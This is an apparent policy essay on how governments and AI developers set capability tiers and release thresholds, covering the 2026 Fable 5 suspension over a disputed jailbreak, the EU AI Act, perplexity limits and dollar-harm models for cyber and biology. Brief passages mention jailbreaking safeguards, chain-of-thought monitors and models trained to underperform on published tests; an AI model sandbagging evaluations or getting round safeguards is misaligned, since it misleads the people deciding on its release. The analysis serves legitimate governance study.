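Two episodes in June 2026 show how the government treated new models while officials were still writing the framework. Anthropic had just released Mythos 5 to selected users and Fable 5, which had the same underlying abilities but more safety filters, to the public. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter forbidding it to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. He threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's report on the letter, carried by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

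The ban applied to foreign nationals anywhere, including those who worked for Anthropic in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon operable. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused.

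Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the jailbreak as little more than asking the model to read a particular piece of code and fix its flaws. This had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Before the launch, Anthropic's teams, the American government, the British AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, one that bypasses the safeguards across a wide range of tasks.

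Both accounts come from interested parties, and no published standard defined how serious a jailbreak must be before a model has to be withdrawn. A capability tier would not have settled the dispute, because Fable and Mythos had the same abilities. The dispute was over whether Fable's filters worked well enough for a public service. A government that wants to block releases on these grounds therefore needs a threshold for safeguards as well as one for capabilities.

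On 26 June the Commerce Department let Mythos 5 return to a limited group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Lutnick lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Fable 5 came back with extra limits designed to meet the government's concerns (Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). Anthropic also promised to let federal authorities test future frontier models before release.

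The episode does show that a government can act fast. Within three weeks, the government obtained changes to the model and a promise of early access, which a slower legal process might not have achieved. But acting so quickly left little time for checks. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export controls bureau, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to. Anthropic still supports a blocking power, but as part of a transparent, fair statutory process based on technical facts. It argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially stop new releases across the industry.

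### GPT-5.6 and how voluntary the system is

OpenAI said it restricted the release of GPT-5.6 because the government had asked it to, and it did not mention a legal order or a formal designation. On 26 June it launched the model as a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch. The Center for American Progress quotes OpenAI's statement and Altman's, along with an Axios report from 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the green light for a broad release. The restricted phase lasted about two weeks.

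The Center for American Progress concludes that the system is voluntary in name only. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already called it a de facto involuntary licensing regime. The administration's defence is the text of the order, which rules out mandatory licensing and sets no penalty for refusing. OpenAI could legally have refused the request.

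The order of events makes this defence less convincing. On Sacks's account, Anthropic refused a request and export controls followed. OpenAI got a request two weeks later and complied. It may have agreed with the government about the risks, and there is no direct evidence that it feared the same treatment, but it already knew what could happen to a company that refused. A system isn't voluntary in any useful sense if a company that refuses loses its product for an unknown length of time.

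A related worry is favouritism. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Rozenshtein notes that, after the Fable directive, the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. This doesn't prove that the directive was a punishment, and the Center for American Progress allows that another administration might have acted the same way. But without published criteria, neither Anthropic nor the government can show whether the company was treated differently.

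De Mooy proposes rules that would have helped in both cases. Each review would have a time limit, and the developer could release the model when it expired unless the government cited a legal power and gave its reasons. The developer would get a written explanation, with secret details removed where necessary, and could appeal to a different authority. Under these rules, the government could still have restricted GPT-5.6, but it would have had to explain why.

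### What American law allows

An executive order can't create a licensing system unless it relies on a power that Congress has already granted, and Just Security points out that Executive Order 14409 does not invoke one. For Fable 5, the Commerce Department relied on export control law. It used an "is informed" letter to notify a single company that it needs a licence. These letters take effect without the usual public consultation, and the department had used them before to block sales of advanced chips to China.

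In a letter dated 18 June, members of the House of Representatives questioned the department about the directive (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They understood that it relied on powers over emerging and foundational technologies and on a rule about foreign military intelligence. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for invoking the rule. But the rule is tied to particular countries, including China and Russia, and the firm knows of no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide. One Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to have the directive struck down.

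The harder legal question is whether using an AI model from abroad is an export at all. The Harvard Law Review calls this unsettled. Rozenshtein considers three things the government might be controlling:

- *The model's weights.* These fit export law best, but users of an online service never receive them. The control would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees.
- *Dangerous answers.* Some answers might count as controlled technology if they help people build or use tools for cyberattacks. That would justify restricting those answers, but not automatically all other use of the model.
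- *Access to the model.* The government has not traditionally treated foreign use of American online software as an export. In January the House passed a bill to extend the rules to remote access, which suggests that its supporters thought the existing law fell short.

Even if the courts accepted the broadest reading of export law, it would be a poor basis for capability tiers because it restricts only foreigners' access. A company that could check nationality might have kept offering Fable to American citizens, however dangerous the model was. De Mooy mentions the Defense Production Act as another way to compel companies. Neither she nor Rozenshtein thinks improvising with existing powers is a good substitute for a law from Congress.

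A licensing law would also have to satisfy the First Amendment's protection of speech, which probably covers a model's algorithms and what people write with its help, but probably not its weights. Requiring permission before release could count as prior restraint, in which the government blocks speech before publication. American courts distrust prior restraint but do not always forbid it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censorship board had to decide quickly, carry the burden of proof and allow prompt review by a court. An AI licensing law with similar safeguards would have a fair chance of surviving a legal challenge. An open-ended power to delay a release without giving reasons would be much harder to defend.

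### Europe's published route

Articles 51 and 52 of the European Union's AI Act set out how a general-purpose model enters the tier for systemic risk. A model belongs there if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

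The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. An annex lists the criteria, which include the model's size, its results on capability tests and its number of business users. After six months, a developer with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation. The Commission publishes a list of the models in the tier.

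This fixes much of what went wrong in the United States. A developer can work out from its own training plans whether it will be in the tier, and it can formally object. The classifying authority still has room for judgement, but the criteria are public.

But the European tier is much broader than the American one. It doesn't separate models that are dangerous in cyber from those that are dangerous in biology, and membership in it would not have shown whether Fable's filters worked. Compute is also an imperfect way to screen models. De Mooy notes that a developer can keep training just below the threshold, or add abilities afterwards with methods that use little compute.

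People can disagree about where to set the threshold even when they use the same measure. De Mooy compares the European threshold with an earlier American one of 10^26 operations, which is ten times higher. Both governments could agree that a model had used 5 × 10^25 operations and still put it in different tiers.

### Whether a threshold can stay secret

De Mooy's main complaint about the American system is that developers can't classify their own models because they aren't allowed to see the threshold. She contrasts this with export rules for encryption, which for decades have included published limits on key length, while the government's assessment methods stayed secret. A software company can look up the limit, compare it with the key length in its own product and know whether the rules apply.

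The case for secrecy is that criminals could use a public benchmark to learn which models are worth stealing or jailbreaking, and which kinds of attack the NSA considers feasible. Developers could also train their models on the published tasks, or teach a model to do badly on them.

These are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, as Astra's possibly inflated score on ExploitBench suggests, but much weaker reasons to hide the threshold. A statement that a model is covered if it can break into a hardened company network without human help gives a criminal no useful instructions. OpenAI has published the wording of its own cyber thresholds and many of Astra's results, so attackers can already tell that Astra is worth their attention.

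The encryption comparison is also limited because anyone can count the bits in a key, while measuring a model's cyber ability takes difficult tests and some judgement. De Mooy therefore proposes a public screen based on compute or capability, followed by classified tests. If twelve models a year were caught by the screen and only four met the secret threshold, the government would carry out eight reviews it didn't strictly need, but every developer would know in advance whether to expect a review.

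Under the order, developers can partly get round the secrecy by asking the government about a model while they are still building it. They get an answer for that model, but they can't check it or predict the answer for the next model. This option helps other governments even less. A British institute could accept an American designation on trust, but it couldn't apply the same test to a British company's model, or work out whether "covered" means roughly the same as OpenAI's High, unless Washington shared the classified threshold.

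## The case for developers setting common tiers themselves

A government that wants to test a new model has to get access from the company that built it, and often needs that company's staff to explain it. Developers see new abilities appear during training, run the tests themselves and can rewrite a threshold in weeks. OpenAI went from suspecting that Astra was Critical to confirming it in under four weeks, while the White House took two months to write its testing framework.

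Speed matters because tests go out of date. If a law had named the two biology tests that OpenAI suspects are saturated, legislators would now have to amend it. Companies can also apply one policy wherever they sell a model. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed on a cyber threshold, it would cover their users in Britain and Japan without a treaty.

Companies would also gain from a common threshold. A developer that holds a model back to build safeguards loses fewer customers if its rivals have to meet the same threshold. Each company would have a reason to check that the others were applying the threshold honestly, and would have staff who could spot a rigged test. The main drawback is that companies could loosen a threshold within weeks, just as they could tighten it.

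### What the Frontier Model Forum has standardised

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes what its members' policies had in common. In mid-2025 the members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They reserved their frameworks for risks where the model adds to what existing tools make possible, the harm could be severe and widespread, there is a credible path to it, and it could happen very fast or be impossible to undo. Every member covered at least two of CBRN weapons, advanced cyberattacks and dangerous autonomous behaviour by the models. That is a loose standard, since two members could meet it with only one of the three fields in common.

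The members also shared a two-step structure. A developer first asks whether a model has an ability that could enable extreme harm without extra safeguards. If it does, the developer adds safeguards and asks whether the remaining risk is low enough to continue training or release the model. The first step assigns the model a capability tier. The second is closer to assigning a risk tier, because it accounts for the safeguards and how well society could cope with an attack. The dispute over Fable 5 was about the second step.

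The Forum did not standardise the levels, the tests or the amount of harm that counts. Its report gives economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars as an example of catastrophe but notes that developers have no common figure, and OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions. The second step, judging the safeguards, is even vaguer. Amazon asks whether safeguards "appropriately mitigate" the risks and OpenAI asks whether they "sufficiently minimize" them, and outsiders cannot tell from those phrases which company is stricter.

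The report leaves the question of how much risk is acceptable to a wider public debate and does not claim that developers should settle it. The Forum's work shows that rivals can agree on a vocabulary and a procedure, but by June 2025 it had not produced a threshold that would put two members' models in the same tier.

### A self-regulator modelled on FINRA

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed that the United States create a stronger body to test the most powerful models before release. He expected industry to provide most of the money because expert staff and large-scale testing are expensive. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

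Hassabis's model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that writes rules for American brokerage firms, inspects the firms and can fine or expel violators. Federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA and approves its rules.

The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported on 24 September that they meant to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. They tentatively called the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

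A Chinese account of the same reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), adds that the heads of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed the government's plan. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before it went any further.

The Authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, accredit independent auditors and specify how developers should carry out promises they have already made. Its most important job for a shared scale would be to set the criteria for which models need assessment. Those criteria would form a common threshold with two tiers, assessed and not assessed, much like the American government's covered and not covered. Unlike with the government's threshold, developers would write the criteria and could read them.

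In September the working group was still debating whether the Authority should run tests itself. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this testing, but some members of the group doubted that it had the resources to keep up. They expected to leave Meta and many makers of open models out of the first round of assessments, though their models could come under the standards later if they reached the threshold.

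The group was also still discussing candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser, and had not yet approached some of them. The Authority does not seem to have launched publicly since, and the companies have not explained what it could do to a member that broke its rules. The comparison with FINRA is weakest here, because a broker that FINRA expels loses most of its business, whereas a developer that disliked its tier could leave the Authority and keep selling its model, unless the members had signed contracts with real penalties.

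### Perplexity as a common limit

On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers compare models by *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text, so that they could set limits together. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) favors this measure because he thinks most of a model's intelligence comes from training it to predict a very large body of data. Other methods, such as fine-tuning, mainly draw that intelligence out, in his view.

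A model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* defines the perplexity of a passage as

*PPL = exp( −(1/t) × Σ log p(xᵢ | earlier tokens) )*

where *t* is the number of tokens predicted and *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a model gave the right tokens in a three-token passage probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The average of their natural logarithms is about −1.39, so the perplexity is exp(1.39), or 4. On average, the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing between four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave the same tokens 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4 would have a perplexity of about 1.8.

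OpenAI publishes the logarithm of its models' perplexity, where lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI saw its models improve dramatically in cybersecurity and mathematics below 0.8, and that a model scoring about 0.76 began to answer long-standing open problems. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be, and OpenAI may not be testing for them.

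Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to pass a certain level, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a specific safety milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, the tools that check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Further limits and milestones would follow. For example, developers might agree not to train past a level of 0.70 until such a successor worked. That would count as a common threshold because it would bind every participant and carry a consequence. But *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (Rosario, 2026) points out that Pachocki named neither a first limit nor a date.

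With this measure, assessors don't need hazardous test questions and don't have to decide how to score refusals, a choice that changed Astra's result on one biology test from a fail to a pass. The measure also reflects better training methods, which a compute threshold misses. A METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks it is much better than compute alone for this reason.

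### What a perplexity score leaves out

Perplexity is an average over a body of text, so it can't show whether a model has one particular dangerous ability. OpenAI's test set is a fixed sample of its own code that it kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Two models could have the same score on that code even if only one had been trained on virology papers. Only that model might be able to help someone make a pathogen, but an assessor couldn't tell from the scores which one it was.

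The score also covers only the first stage of training. Mint's *Explained* lists weaknesses that Pachocki himself acknowledged, including that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved a great deal through later training and reasoning. A limit just below GPT-4's score would have missed most of that progress.

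Comparing companies is harder still, because they split text into tokens differently. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* tested 19 models on the same text and found that these differences could change measured perplexity by up to 21.6%. The fall in OpenAI's log score from 0.99 to 0.76 is a similar change, about 21% in perplexity. The two figures come from different texts and models, but they suggest that a change in how text is split could look like several years of progress. The paper offers a way to correct for this, but developers would still need a common test set that none of them had trained on, and OpenAI is unlikely to give its rivals its private code.

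OpenAI admits its set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of its progress graph may be an artefact of the measurement. The score also has a floor, because some text is inherently unpredictable, and nobody knows how low that floor is. Pachocki thinks smaller improvements will bring larger gains in ability as models approach it, which would make it hard to choose sensible intervals between limits.

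Perplexity therefore looks more useful for deciding when to test more closely, which is how Koessler and colleagues use compute, than for assigning tiers. Even this use would require other companies to publish their perplexity scores. Mowshowitz has called on Anthropic and Google to do so, though Anthropic has said it prefers capability tests.

### The White House Accord

Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord as a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company promised to monitor its models in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator would also check the monitoring, and an independent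 committee of the board would receive the reports.

CNA reported that the companies set some dates at a meeting with officials on 3 December. By 31 December they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they will put their controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have the board committee meet.

The Accord doesn't set common tiers. It has no capability levels and no threshold at which a company must act, and its minimum standards are internal. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord doesn't specify a common auditor or a single testing method. Two companies could meet every deadline even if one released a model to the public that the other would have restricted to vetted users.

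The companies promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and they could agree on a shared threshold at those meetings. Altman cited this promise when he backed Pachocki's proposal, according to Mint. But only Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are involved in all three of the Forum, the planned Authority and the Accord. Amazon and Microsoft belong to the Forum but did not sign the Accord, so a threshold agreed under the Accord would not automatically apply to them.

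### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Several developers reserve the right to relax their safeguards in response to a competitor's actions. The Frontier Model Forum's report collected these clauses as they stood in June 2025. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another company has verifiably released a similarly capable system without comparable protections. It must first confirm that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change and keep stronger safeguards than the rival.

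Google may lower its security level for a model that is not meaningfully different from widely available models, if those models have not demonstrably contributed to severe risks. Anthropic could reconsider its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent protections, but it promised to remain more cautious than that rival and to press for regulation. Microsoft, Meta and Amazon make the comparison earlier, when they assess what a model adds to existing tools.

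These clauses make sense because once anyone can download an equally capable model, restricting a second one stops few attackers and denies it to people who would use it well. But they also let the least careful developer influence everyone else's safeguards. OpenAI promises to be more protective than a rival, but it could keep that promise with weak safeguards if the rival has almost none.

Small increases can add up as well, a problem the Forum's report calls "risk creep". Suppose each developer releases a model only if it adds less than $100 million in expected yearly harm to what is already possible. If five companies release models one after another and each model adds $60 million, the total rises by $300 million even though no company has crossed the threshold.

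Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 is stronger evidence that promises weaken under competition. In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In a close race no company has such a lead, so the new condition removes the pause when developers are under the most pressure to neglect safety.

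### Why a joint promise might hold

Supporters of joint standards can reply that Anthropic's retreat shows the weakness of promises a company makes alone. Suppose, with invented figures, that two developers earn $8 billion a year each if both keep strict safeguards and $6 billion each if both relax them. If only one relaxes, it earns $10 billion and the other earns $4 billion. Each company earns more by relaxing, whatever the other does, so both relax and earn $6 billion each instead of $8 billion.

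A separate promise doesn't change those figures. Suppose instead that the companies sign an agreement that fines either one $3 billion for relaxing its safeguards. If the other company keeps its safeguards, a company earns $7 billion after the fine by relaxing and $8 billion by staying strict. If the other company relaxes, it earns $3 billion by relaxing and $4 billion by staying strict. Each company now does better by keeping its safeguards, whatever the other does.

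The companies' policies support this reasoning. Google warned in its framework that some safeguards have much less social value unless others adopt them too. The Forum's report similarly argues that developers may be unable to keep a fixed standard of risk without industry-wide or international standards. The clauses about rivals can therefore be read as offers to be strict if everyone else is.

The argument holds only if someone can detect a breach and impose the fine. Outside auditors might detect a breach, but no company has yet agreed to a fine, and the Authority's enforcement powers are still unknown. A developer outside the agreement could also release a model with weak safeguards, and the members would face the same pressure again. That could happen soon, because Meta and many open-model developers are outside the first round of assessments.

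### What competitors may agree on

Antitrust law limits what the companies can agree to. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an industry standard against its harm to competition, but they treat a plain agreement to fix prices or limit output as illegal whatever its benefits. A common definition of a cyber tier would probably be lawful if any developer could use it. A promise by three leading companies not to train better models would be much riskier, because a court might see it as a limit on output.

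A safety motive may not be enough of a defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society barred its members from competing on price because it thought cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court held that the society couldn't defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. Developers who say that racing makes AI unsafe would be making a similar argument, although they could answer that they were limiting one hazardous activity and still competing on price and quality.

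Developers who set common tiers could also use them to exclude rivals. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit packed a standards meeting with their supporters to keep plastic conduit out of an influential electrical code. The Supreme Court refused them immunity from antitrust law. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, has already accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. His accusation doesn't show that the planned Authority would be illegal, but it would be more convincing if the Authority set a threshold that only its founders could afford to test for.

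Government supervision would also reduce the antitrust risk. Courts have sometimes held that securities regulation displaces antitrust law, partly because the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises the conduct. The planned Authority would have no such supervisor, so its members would have to rely on ordinary antitrust rules or ask Congress for an exemption. Without an exemption, they could share definitions and tests fairly safely, but agreeing to hold a model back would be much riskier legally.

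## The case for separate schemes with a common minimum

Developers could keep their own levels, names and safeguards and still accept a common minimum. If a law set the minimum, the companies would not need to agree on one among themselves, and that would remove most of the antitrust risk.

Separate schemes let developers try different approaches. OpenAI dropped its lower levels a year before Google DeepMind added some, and nobody yet knows which choice works better. A single scale would have forced the same choice on both. A company that publishes weights may also need to act at a lower level of capability than one that serves only vetted customers. With a common minimum, a developer can still be stricter than its rivals without persuading them first, and a mistake in one scheme does not spread to the others.

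The minimum is meant to stop companies competing on leniency. Anterola and colleagues argue that when outsiders can't compare thresholds, a company can claim the same commitments as its competitors while applying weaker ones, which puts pressure on the competitors to do the same. They point to two models from April 2026. On the simulated company network, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. OpenAI treated its model as High, added safeguards and started an access programme for vetted users. Anthropic's model did better, but the company's main policy had no cyber threshold. If the minimum had required safeguards for any model that completed the attack once, both companies would have had to add them.

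### Translating cyber thresholds into dollars

Companies can word their thresholds differently as long as someone can work out what the thresholds mean in a common unit. For cyber, Anterola and colleagues use expected yearly harm in dollars. They divide cybercrime into ten pathways, such as phishing, ransomware and attacks on critical infrastructure. The harm the model adds is the change in expected harm on each pathway, summed over all ten:

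*added harm = Σⱼ (N₁ⱼ × P₁ⱼ × h₁ⱼ − N₀ⱼ × P₀ⱼ × h₀ⱼ)*

Here *N* is the number of attempts, *P* is the success rate, *h* is the harm per success, and *j* is the pathway. Values with the model are marked 1, and values without it are marked 0.

Their baseline is $500 billion a year, the central estimate of Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), who give a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported $16.6 billion to the FBI in 2024, but that figure excludes unreported losses. The added harm is what a model as capable as Mythos Preview would cause if offered as a public service. Four of the ten pathways show how the calculation works.

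| Pathway | Attempts without AI | Success rate | Harm per success | Baseline harm | Extra attempts with AI | Their success rate | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing for passwords | 80 million | 10% | $10,000 | $80 billion | 16 million | 12% | $19.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | 2 million | 17% | $250,000 | $85 billion | 300,000 | 20% | $15 billion |
| Ransomware against large firms | 50,000 | 50% | $4 million | $100 billion | 5,000 | 60% | $12 billion |
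| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 60 | 10% | $3 billion | $18 billion | 1.2 | 0.2% | $7 million |

The 60% success rate for ransomware comes directly from Mythos Preview completing 6 of 10 runs. The ten pathways together add $67.9 billion a year.

The next step is to adjust for the release condition. Each release condition has a separate multiplier for each level of attacker, because vetting keeps some attackers out better than others. Anterola and colleagues build the multiplier from five quantities:

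*s = A × C × T × D + L*

*A* is the attackers' chance of getting access, *C* the share of the model's capability they can still use, *T* the volume of use the limits allow, *D* the chance that monitoring misses them, and *L* leakage outside the intended channel. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% of phishing gangs pass the checks and keep the model's full capability, usage limits halve their output, and monitoring misses one gang in five. The multiplier is then 0.01 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.001, before any leakage. A state intelligence service posing as a legitimate company might pass the same checks almost every time, so its multiplier would be much higher.

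| Release condition | Multiplier | Added yearly harm |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public service | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public service with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use | Close to 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

They use $1 billion, the damage figure in California's and New York's laws, as a benchmark. To stay under it, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% (1 ÷ 67.9) of what public access allows. For a benchmark of $500 million, the figure is about 0.7%. A public service is far over the benchmark even with filters, while release to vetted users is under it.

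### How much of the cyber result is guesswork

Outside evidence supports the $500 billion total and the success rate on the simulated network. Most of the other inputs are guesses, and Anterola and colleagues say so. They divided the baseline among the ten pathways so that the rows add up to $500 billion. They chose the number of extra attempts and most of the success rates themselves, and cite no source for the multipliers.

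The multipliers matter most for the decision a developer faces. If vetting let through a little more than three times as much misuse as the multipliers imply, release to vetted users would also exceed $1 billion. To check this, an auditor would need data on how often impostors pass identity checks, monitoring fails and attackers take over genuine accounts, and some of that data may not be public. The allowed exposure also depends on the baseline cost of cybercrime. It is about 7% of public access if cybercrime costs $100 billion a year, and about 0.7% if it costs $1 trillion.

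Anterola and colleagues therefore make a strong claim only about public access, where the estimated harm exceeds $1 billion across the whole range. The calculation ignores defenders' use of AI, but they show that including it wouldn't change the conclusion. Even if defensive AI cancelled all the added harm from less skilled attackers, about $18 billion would remain.

The total may also be too low because it counts only extra attempts. If existing ransomware gangs used the model too, and their success rate against large firms rose from 50% to 60%, that alone would add $20 billion.

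The comparison with the law is loose because the legal figure of $1 billion applies to damage from a single incident, whereas the $67.9 billion is a yearly total of mostly small crimes. A million phishing losses of $10,000 each come to $10 billion, but none of them is a catastrophe in the legal sense.

A more serious problem is that the dollar figure doesn't show where the threshold should be. A model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion a year, mostly by helping with phishing and fraud, which is about 50 times the benchmark. Anterola and colleagues avoid this problem by justifying their lowest trigger without the dollar figure. The harm model helps compare ways of releasing a model, but setting the trigger requires other evidence.

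### The lowest cyber trigger

The proposed trigger is the first completed attack on the simulated network. No model released before 2026 had completed one, so Anterola and colleagues treat it as a real change in ability. They also think it is harder to dispute than a chosen success rate such as 5%. Testers would fix in advance the number of runs, the software around the model and a budget of 100 million tokens. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens gets models up to 59% further, and the gains show no sign of levelling off. A model that fails every run in the test might therefore succeed for an attacker who uses more tokens.

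The rule uses a lower confidence bound to keep one noisy run from deciding the result. The Clopper–Pearson (exact) method calculates the range of true success rates that could plausibly have produced the observed number of successes. For 2 successes in 10 runs, the 95% range is about 3% to 56%. The trigger fires when the bottom of the range is above zero.

Unfortunately, this doesn't prevent a single run from deciding. For one success in *n* runs, the lower bound *L* is the true rate at which a model would have only a 2.5% chance of succeeding at least once:

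*1 − (1 − L)ⁿ = 0.025*

With one success in ten runs, *L* is 1 − 0.975^(1/10), or about 0.0025. The bound is above zero after one success in any number of runs, because a model with a true success rate of zero could never have succeeded. One completed attack therefore triggers the rule as written, just as it would without the confidence bound.

The result then depends heavily on the number of runs. A model that completes the attack 2% of the time would set off the trigger in about 18% of ten-run tests and 87% of hundred-run tests. A developer who wanted to avoid the trigger would push for as few runs as possible.

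The rule needs a minimum rate above zero so that a single successful run can't set off the trigger. If the lower bound had to exceed 1%, a model would need two successes in ten runs, for which the bound is about 2.5%. If it had to exceed 5%, a model would need three successes, for which the bound is about 6.7%, and GPT-5.5 would not have set off the trigger. With 30 runs and a minimum of 1%, a model would also need three successes. The table gives the chance that a model sets off the trigger under each rule, assuming that the runs are independent.

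| Model's true success rate | At least 1 in 10, the rule as written | At least 2 in 10 | At least 3 in 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 40% | 9% | 19% |
| 20% | 89% | 62% | 96% |

The 30-run rule looks best. It rarely flags a model that almost never succeeds and rarely misses one that succeeds a fifth of the time, though it triples the cost of testing. The parties would have to defend the choice of 1%, which is the kind of argument Anterola and colleagues hoped to avoid. A cautious regulator could also decide to act after one completed attack, but then the confidence bound adds nothing and the rule should state that threshold directly.

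The best models had already passed this trigger by April 2026, so it can't distinguish between them. Anterola and colleagues propose higher triggers for models that find software flaws on their own and for models that break into hardened targets. They suggest measuring the ability to find flaws with CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks based on real flaws. The best score they cite is about 20%, and they have not set a passing score.

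### Why biology has no number

For biology, Anterola and colleagues count casualties instead of dollars. They divide an attack into six stages, from planning and acquiring materials to delivering the weapon and evading detection. The attacker has to get through every stage, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each one.

As an invented example, suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of planning an attack correctly and chances of 5%, 20% and 5% of succeeding at three practical stages. The chance of succeeding at all four steps is 0.025%. If a model made the planning certain to succeed, that chance would double to only 0.05%. A model can therefore score high on knowledge tests but change the danger only slightly.

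The practical stages may protect less than these figures suggest. An attacker who can try three independent routes through a stage, each with a 5% chance of working, has about a 14% chance that at least one works. Laboratory automation and AI tools for biological design could also make these stages easier.

Anterola and colleagues give no number because there is no evidence to support one. In cyber, researchers can check their estimates against breach reports and simulated networks. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody has a usable figure for attempts, success rates or casualties. Biology also has no counterpart to the simulated network, meaning a test that covers the whole attack, has outside validation and is still hard enough to tell strong models apart.

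In Anthropic's trials with human participants, Claude Opus 4 raised participants' scores by a factor of 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 by a factor of 1.97, just short of the threshold of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Claude Opus 4.6 then seemed slightly less helpful than Claude Opus 4.5. The trials were small and Anthropic published no confidence intervals for them, so these differences may be noise.

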